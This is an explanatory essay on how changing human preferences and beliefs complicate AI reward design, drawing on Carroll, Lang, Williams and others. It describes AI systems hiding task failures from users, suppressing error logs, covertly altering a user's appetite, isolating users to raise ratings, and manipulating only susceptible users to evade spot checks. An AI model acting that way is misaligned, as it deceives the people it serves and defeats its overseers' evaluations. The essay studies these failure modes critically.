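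In one example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a closer branch. Suppose the café is worth 10 to her, the doughnut is worth 6, and k is 1. At the start, the café is five steps away and worth 10/6, or about 1.7, while the doughnut is three steps away and worth 6/4, or 1.5. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6, while the café is still two steps away and worth 10/3, or about 3.3. So she can prefer the café at the start and still end up with a doughnut.

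Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she didn't know was closed. Her route is consistent with a strong liking for noodles if she believed the shop was open. The method assigns a probability to each explanation. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain such routes in their own words, false beliefs were among the most common explanations.

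In another test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model without discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges also chose the café as the agent's preference. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so the judges' result is compatible with an even split. It shows little more than that many people don't equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

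The method can find only the kinds of mistakes its designers included. They didn't include hunger, so if Alice had stopped for a doughnut because she was unusually hungry, the model would have attributed her stop to temptation, inconsistency or a liking for doughnuts.

### Separating errors from goals

A better method might seem able to work out the list of possible mistakes from enough behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't supply it. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all the person's biases. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation, then

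p(R) = π.

One possible planner ignores the reward function R and always produces π, so it satisfies the equation for every R. Even an observer who knows π perfectly therefore can't rule out any reward function. Watching the person in more situations won't help, since π already specifies what the person does in every situation.

A natural reply is that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd:

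- The person wants nothing and does everything by reflex.
- The person finds each thing he does rewarding in itself, and always takes the most rewarding action available at that moment.
- The person dislikes everything he does, and always takes the worst action available.

Each program needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible account needs much more, such as how far an irrelevant number can affect what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For any sensible account, there is also another, about equally simple, in which all the person's goals are reversed and the planner works against them. We therefore can't determine from simplicity alone whether a man who eats breakfast likes food, or hates it and always acts against his own goals.

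Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable programming language, the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any others. They only conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. In practice nobody would believe that a man eats breakfast because he hates food, but some of the rival accounts in this dispute are not absurd. A heroin user would behave the same way whether he wants heroin and is good at getting it, or wants to stay off it and plans badly when he craves it.

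Asking him doesn't avoid the problem, because what he would say is also behaviour. To treat "I wish I could stop" as better evidence of his goals than his purchases, the observer has to assume that he is sincere and knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They add that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. But this agreement has limits, as American and Indian participants in a 1984 study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

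### What other evidence adds

With a few such assumptions, an observer can learn a good deal about which kind of change occurred. If people can usually report their beliefs, the drinker can say that he thinks his glass holds gin, and the conference guest can say on Tuesday that he now thinks he has a 25 per cent chance of being hungry. The guest's offer of £2.50 then means that the buffet is still worth £10 to him when he is hungry, so his taste hasn't changed.

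The grocery service could measure the woman's appetite without asking her if it knew when she had last eaten. It would then find that she preferred crisps to fruit by about 2.2 when she was hungry, and fruit to crisps by about 0.8 when she was full. Both figures would stay the same when she started shopping after dinner.

Those figures describe what she chooses in each state for that moment. They don't show what she would choose in one state for when she is in the other, which is what distinguishes the eater from Diana. Most data from recommender systems has this limitation. Carroll and colleagues note that these systems generally treat clicks as rewards, and that each click reflects the user's cognitive state at the time.

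An observer therefore needs to ask people in each state about both states, as the study of hungry and full bidders did. But Krügel and Uhl's objection also applies to these answers. Paying a person for correctly predicting what she will take helps, as does repeating the test with her appetite the same on both occasions. Suppose she orders fruit while full and takes crisps when hungry.

| Explanation | What did she expect to take? | Would she still switch if equally full both times? |
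|---|---|---|
| She mispredicted her hunger | Fruit | No |
| She foresaw her hunger and disagreed with it | Crisps | No |
| Present bias she didn't foresee | Fruit | Yes |
| Present bias she foresaw | Crisps | Yes |

Several of these may be true of her at once. The people in Amsterdam who switched even though they were full both times fit the last two rows. Read and van Leeuwen didn't ask them what they had expected to take, so their results don't distinguish between those rows.

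If she expected to take crisps, she might pay to make her order of fruit binding. That would be good evidence that she wasn't mistaken about her hunger. It wouldn't show that fruit was her real preference, because just before dinner she might pay to cancel the order if given the chance.

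## How the answer changes what an AI system is asked to optimise

If an AI system fills grocery orders for the woman who orders fruit when she is full and takes crisps when she is hungry, its designers have to decide which of her ratings it should maximise. They also have to decide whether her appetite is one of the circumstances she rates or part of the values she uses to rate them. The breakfast case is simple enough to show exactly how much the second decision matters.

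### Four chances to serve breakfast

Suppose an assistant decides four times in a row whether to serve the eater a plate of eggs or wait. The eater starts hungry. Serving leaves him full at the next step, and waiting leaves him hungry. As before, a plate is worth 10 to him when he is hungry and −5 when he is full, and waiting is worth 0.

If hunger is part of the state s, the assistant does best by serving on alternate steps, for a total of 10 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 20. A third plate would have to come right after another, which would lower the total to at most 15.

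If hunger belongs only to the cognitive state θ, the hungry reward function gives 10 to every plate and the full one gives −5, so the designers need a rule for choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules, which they call objectives, and four are enough to show the range. With H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1, they are:

- Initial reward: maximise the expected value of Σₜ R_{θ₀}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The cognitive state the person starts in rates every step.
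- Final reward: maximise the expected value of Σₜ R_{θ_H}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The cognitive state the person ends in rates every step.
- Real-time reward: maximise the expected value of Σₜ R_{θₜ}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The person rates each step by the state he is in when it begins.
- ParetoUD: let EU_θ(π) be the expected total that R_θ gives to a policy π. Keep only the policies with EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could reach. From these, choose one that can't be improved by one θ's standard without becoming worse by another's. (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability".)

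The last column of the table adds up how the eater would rate each step as it happened.

| Objective | What the assistant does | Score on that objective | Total of his ratings at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Serves four times | 40 | −5 |
| Final reward | Serves three times, then waits | 30 | 0 |
| Real-time reward | Serves on alternate steps | 20 | 20 |
| ParetoUD | Never serves | 0 by either function | 0 |

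Under initial reward, the man rates all four plates at 10 because he is hungry at the first step, although he will enjoy only one of them. He would have been better off with no breakfast. Under final reward, the assistant stops after three plates only to influence his verdict by keeping him hungry until he gives it. If it served a fourth, he would be full and rate all four at −5.

ParetoUD rules out serving a hungry man breakfast because the reward function he would have when full gives any plate −5 and inaction 0. It does so even though he would have that reward function only if he had eaten.

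The remaining objectives produce a similar range of results. One rates each step by the cognitive state the person would have been in if the assistant had done nothing. The eater would have stayed hungry, so the assistant serves four times. Another uses real-time reward but forbids any change to the natural sequence of cognitive states. It allows one plate, at the end, because on Carroll and colleagues' definition the sequence stops before the last action takes effect. A myopic assistant, which considers only the present step, serves on alternate steps and gets 20. The eighth objective uses one cognitive state as the correct standard, and the assistant serves four plates or none depending on whether the designers choose the man's hungry state or his full one.

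In this form the breakfast case is normatively ambiguous, like Diana's. No policy maximises EU_θ(π) for both values of θ, because the function for the hungry state is highest when the assistant always serves breakfast, and the function for the full state is highest when it never does.

The ambiguity disappears if the designers record hunger as a fact in s and ask the eater, both when he is hungry and when he is full, to rate a plate eaten hungry and a plate eaten full. He gives the same answers each time, so the two reward functions are identical, and initial, final and real-time reward become the same sum, with a maximum of 20. ParetoUD gives the same result, since serving on alternate steps scores higher than inaction under both functions and no plan scores higher under either. It no longer matters whether anyone calls hunger a change of value. The assistant went wrong earlier because its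 designers had collected ratings that left hunger out.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations, because inaction always passes its test. The breakfast case supports this criticism when the two selves rate all plates alike. But the same rule recommends sensible breakfasts once both selves state conditional preferences, so some of the inaction comes from how designers collect ratings. Some would remain in cases like Diana's, because her tired and energised selves disagree about the same nudges. Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is conservative, and suggest that if a system has no room for unambiguously good actions, its designers should reconsider whether to build it.

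### Influence over appetite and mood

The assistant could score no more than 20 because it could make the eater hungry only by waiting. Suppose it can also secretly add something to his coffee that restores his appetite right after each plate. It can then serve him four plates, each while he is hungry, and score 40. It would do this under both real-time reward and the single reward function with hunger in the state. The two selves' agreement on conditional preferences does not prevent this, because they were asked only what a plate is worth to a hungry man, not about being made hungry.

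A reward based on reducing hunger would remove this gain by penalising the hunger that the assistant causes. The designers could also ask the eater what he thinks of the coffee. If he would pay more than 10 to avoid each dose, the assistant does best not to use the coffee, since a single dose makes room for only one more good plate. Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can't express this objection directly, because they rate events in the world and not changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest extending the functions to cover such changes.

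The drug increases reward immediately, but slower kinds of influence can also increase it if the assistant plans far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models in which a person can be in one of two cognitive states and the system can move them irreversibly from the first to the second. If the average real-time reward per step is higher after the move than it could be without it, the system will make the move whenever its planning horizon is long enough.

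A companion app's user might rate an ordinary day with it at 3. The app could spend ten days making him anxious about his friends, which he would rate at −2 a day, and afterwards he would depend on the app and rate each day at 4. Over H days, his ratings would total 3H if the app left his friendships alone and 4(H − 10) − 20, or 4H − 60, if it isolated him. Isolating him gives the higher total over any period longer than 60 days, so an app that maximised his total rating would do it if it planned a year ahead but not if it planned only a month ahead.

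A short horizon prevents influence that takes time to produce results, but it also encourages influence whose harms appear later. For example, a recommender system that considers only the next click will show clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust its recommendations less later. With a longer horizon, the system would take that loss of trust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

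Judging an AI system's actions only by a person's initial reward function removes the direct benefit of changing what that person wants, but it creates other problems. One of Carroll and colleagues' examples is a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants at the outset, when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The same problem can arise within hours if a woman's birth plan says to withhold an anaesthetic and she asks for one during labour. An assistant that treated her pain as noise would keep passing on the original instruction.

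Optimising a person's initial reward does not reliably prevent an AI system from influencing them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate the life and rate each further step at −10. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will come to reject that ambition.

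Designers who leave too much out of the reward function therefore risk overriding the person, while those who include too much reward the system for influencing the person's appetite or mood. Current training methods already involve this choice, though developers usually don't state it. Recommender systems that treat clicks as rewards in effect use real-time reward. The standard way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because raters compare answers after reading them, when flattery or a confident tone has already affected their judgment. Learning a person's reward function once and then optimising it over long conversations comes closest to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues stress that all these matches depend on simplifications.

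*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) also describes training on preferences as aiming at a snapshot. Developers fix the training signal when they collect the data, and the deployed model keeps optimising for it as the user and the world change. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, the agent keeps an explicit memory of each user's preferences and revises it as they drift, for example when a favourite drink changes. Such an agent would have to tell satiation from a change of taste every day. If a user turns down a fourth coffee, the agent should record that three were enough, because recording that he no longer likes coffee would lead it to give him none the next morning.

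### Failures the user doesn't see

The hunger exercise also works for beliefs. Suppose an assistant faces four tasks in a row that it can't complete. Each time, it can tell the user so, which is worth 0, or hide the failure. An informed user rates a hidden failure at −5, while a deceived user rates it at +5 because he takes a clean report as proof of success. The user starts out informed. At each later step, he is deceived if the assistant has just hidden a failure and informed if it has just told him.

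Under initial reward, the assistant always tells the user about failures. Under final reward, it hides all four, because the user, who is deceived by the end, rates them at 20 in total. Under real-time reward, it also hides all four, because this earns −5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 10, more than it could get by being honest. ParetoUD rules out hiding, because the informed user would object and telling counts as inaction.

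| Objective | Plates served in four steps | Failures hidden in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 4 | 0 |
| Final reward | 3 | 4 |
| Real-time reward | 2 | 4 |
| ParetoUD | 0 | 0 |

Most people would want two plates and no hidden failures, but none of the four objectives delivers both. The objective that handles appetite well also rewards deception. Designers who include both hunger and belief in θ and apply the same rule to them will therefore mishandle at least one of them.

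Conditional preferences remove this disagreement as well. Even the deceived user would say that a clean report hiding a failure is worth −5. If the designers ask him that, and record in s whether the task really failed, all four objectives favour telling him about the failure. But he will rate the actual report +5 because, unlike the eater, who usually knows whether he is hungry, he doesn't know that his task failed. Somebody else has to supply that information.

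Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, engineers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the system learns to score well on that model. The standard theory assumes that the evaluator sees everything that happened. Lang and colleagues instead assumed that the evaluator sees only part of it and guesses the rest.

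Write s for the full sequence of events, o(s) for what the evaluator observes of it, and G(s) for how good the sequence really is by the evaluator's own standards. Let B(s′ | o(s)) be the probability the evaluator gives to sequence s′ after seeing o(s). The evaluator then rates the sequence at

G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′).

Suppose a working installation is worth 5 to a user and a failed one −5, and a clean log makes him 80 per cent sure that the installation worked. He then rates a hidden failure at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3, and a failure with a visible error message at −5. Hiding the message raises his rating by 8 without fixing the installation. The user who rates the failure at +5 is the extreme case, in which a clean log makes him certain that the installation worked.

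Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same observations, standard RLHF favours the policies with the highest average G_obs, even where these differ from the policies with the highest average G. They call the amount by which G_obs exceeds G the overestimation error, and the amount by which it falls short the underestimation error. So on average

G_obs = G + overestimation − underestimation.

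A policy that is best by G_obs but not by G will look better than one that is best by G but not by G_obs, but be worse. By the equation, it must produce more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation and the decrease in underestimation overjustification.

Overjustification leaves the evaluator less mistaken, but the effort to inform the evaluator makes the system's results worse. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly hour with her adviser proving how much she did last week, so they never discuss what to do next.

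They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software while a user reads the log. In one example, the assistant can suppress error messages. An empty log could mean that the installation failed and the assistant hid the failure, or that the assistant never tried. If the user isn't suspicious enough, training favours suppressing the messages. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the assistant can switch on a long, detailed log that the user would prefer not to see. If the user is too suspicious of silence, training favours the long log. So neither trusting nor distrusting the assistant is safe in general.

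Engineers could try to correct for this by including the evaluator's beliefs in the model. Lang and colleagues tested this in four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. The corrected method found the truly best policy in three of the four, and standard RLHF in none. In the remaining version, the assistant kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed messages, so his feedback reveals only an average of how he values the two cases. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would be ambiguous there too.

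With real people, engineers would have to know what each person infers from each observation, which varies between people. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the feedback would determine those values if the assumed beliefs were correct. That condition fails in the version where the assistant kept hiding errors.

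### Judging by correct beliefs

A designer might prefer the objective that Carroll and colleagues mention, which rates every event as the person would under correct beliefs. Suppose θ could be split into beliefs b and everything else, v. One could then write the objective as

Σₜ R_{(vₜ, b*)}(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁),

where b* stands for correct beliefs. A hidden failure counts as −5 however pleased the user is, so deceiving him gains the assistant nothing. The man who mistakes petrol for gin gets neither petrol nor a lecture about his values, and his appetite and moods, which belong to v, still count as they come.

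Someone has to specify b*, the correct beliefs. If the belief is about how to install a program, an engineer can check whether the program runs. If a system has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, someone has to judge whether the theories are true, and the system's developer may be a party to the dispute. It is unclear whether the new conviction of the woman who stopped eating pork after hearing a moral argument belongs in b, her beliefs, or v, her values. If it belongs in b, the designer has to decide whether eating pork is wrong before the assistant can order food for her.

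In practice, the system's own beliefs would take the place of b*. A waiter who wrongly thinks the fish is old will refuse to serve a good meal, believing he is doing what an informed customer would want. An equally confident assistant could do this to millions of people, and their complaints would have little effect if it treated the complaints as further evidence of ignorance. One safeguard is to limit the objective to facts that the user could check, and to show the user the evidence instead of acting on it silently.

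The objective also gives the assistant no reason to inform anyone. If the assistant has already decided correctly, the score is the same whether or not the user understands the decision. Many people care about not being misled even when it would not harm them in any other way, and an assistant would respect that only if the designers included it in v or in the description of events.

### Evidence from simulated and real users

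In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, similar to a thumbs-up rating. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the rest.

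Manipulating a susceptible user raises the model's ratings because the user gives the rating while in the state that the manipulation produced. If the model can tell which users are susceptible, it can manipulate only them and lose no ratings from the others. An engineer who checked a random sample of conversations would therefore see mostly good behaviour. The experiment used simulated users, however, so it shows what such training rewards but not how often real people give in to manipulation.

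Research on real conversations supports the same conclusion about beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for cases in which people using an AI assistant had lost touch with reality, their own judgement or their own way of acting. It found that some users had adopted false beliefs that the assistant endorsed, then acted on them by filing documents, ending relationships, moving house or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. Other users had sent messages that the assistant drafted for them, in matters such as relationships, and regretted it afterwards, with one writing that "it wasn't me".

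The first group is a problem if an assistant is judged by its users' final verdict. People who had broken off a relationship because of a false belief would probably rate the assistant well, as Bob does, but the same conversations would count as failures under an objective based on correct beliefs. The people who regretted their messages are an easier case, because their later judgement agrees with an outsider's.

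The same research found no confirmed case in which an assistant had distorted a user's value judgements. This could mean beliefs are easier to shift than values, at least within a conversation, but the research may also have missed cases. Its evidence came from what people told the assistant, and users may feel regret without mentioning it there. People can also change without noticing, which *Who's in Charge?* compares to losing oneself in a relationship and recognising it only years later. A distorted value is also much harder for an outsider to identify than a false belief about a conspiracy, so the research was less likely to find one.

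Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment with 689,003 users, in which changing what appeared in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This result shows a change of mood. They also cite a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American election read less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Those effects could reflect changes in mood, information or political values, and the measures Kanwal and Tran report don't distinguish between them.

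### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that avoiding all influence is neither possible nor desirable, so they propose limiting it. Their model distinguishes the state of the world xₜ, the person's preferences θₜ and the person's beliefs bₜ. It also separates the system's actions, aₜ, from the way designers have arranged the interaction, mₜ, such as how a screen frames the options. Any of these variables can affect any other at the next step.

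So they treat beliefs as separate from preferences. Their treatment of hunger is less clear. They describe it as one of the bodily states that change preferences, and count immediate wants as one layer of θ, alongside practical goals, identity and values. On that reading, breakfast changes the eater's preferences, but only in the shallowest layer, immediate wants.

The system should increase the person's well-being as far as it can estimate it, subject to constraints on how it changes the person. One constraint limits conflict between the layers. If D_coh measures how much the layers disagree at a given moment, then over a whole interaction

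Σₜ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε,

where sₜ here combines the state of the world with the person's beliefs, γ is a discount factor and ε is the amount of conflict that the designers will tolerate. Another constraint, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when judging it from their final preferences.

Alice asked her assistant to keep her away from unhealthy food, but it soothed her into eating it without guilt. Her craving for fast food used to conflict with her concern for her health, and the assistant ended the conflict by weakening the concern. Her layers now agree, and she endorses what happened. Her case would satisfy both constraints, more easily than if the assistant had kept its promise and left her tempted every evening. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation and how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs,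 and Alice's protection would have to come mainly from these limits. Designers would need to decide which shifts count and how large a shift is too large. If every change in the shallowest layer counted, an ordinary change such as no longer being hungry after breakfast would use up the limit.

### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned with preferences at all. They accept that using informed preferences is a partial solution, which works when people change only by learning about the world or about what they like. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate efforts to become different, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. The later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones, so appealing to informed preferences gives no reason to favour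 either.

They propose that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role. For a narrow task such as buying groceries, they think it is often reasonable to sum up what matters in a single reward function, as long as nobody uses it outside that setting. A general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, which society would have to define collectively. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and that it leaves hard choices to the person while helping them make an informed decision. It also respects the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values grow and change without manipulating them.

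On this view, an assistant can help with breakfast without a theory of appetite. It asks the person whether he wants eggs, accepts his answer even if it changes an hour later, and doesn't drug his coffee to influence what he wants. It reports a failed installation because honest reporting is part of the job, even if the user would have been happier with a log that hid the failure. The person's later satisfaction no longer determines whether the assistant did well, so the assistant can't improve its score just by changing him.

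Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much existing training already works this way, whatever its developers call it. Raters who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or true, rather than report what they themselves want as users. Their comparisons are evidence about a standard, which is the real target of the training.

This approach gives less guidance where parts of the ideal conflict. When Diana is tired and tells her trainer to leave her alone, respect for her choice favours stopping, but if she values keeping fit, respect for that value favours one more nudge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that values can take priority over immediate requests, but Diana's trainer would first have to know whether her refusal is a passing craving for rest or a considered view. They also want assistants to allow changes of value that come about in "normatively acceptable"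 ways, so somebody still has to decide which ways are acceptable. The proposal makes it possible to serve many people well without classifying every change in what they want, but changes that an assistant might itself have caused still need to be classified.

People also have to teach an AI system standards, and those people can be deceived. Lang and colleagues assume an evaluator with a single, unchanging reward function, and justify this partly by pointing to evaluators who follow a written constitution or specification. Their result therefore applies to training on standards as well as on preferences. If raters reward an assistant for honest reports but can't see what it did, they will also reward reports that only look honest.
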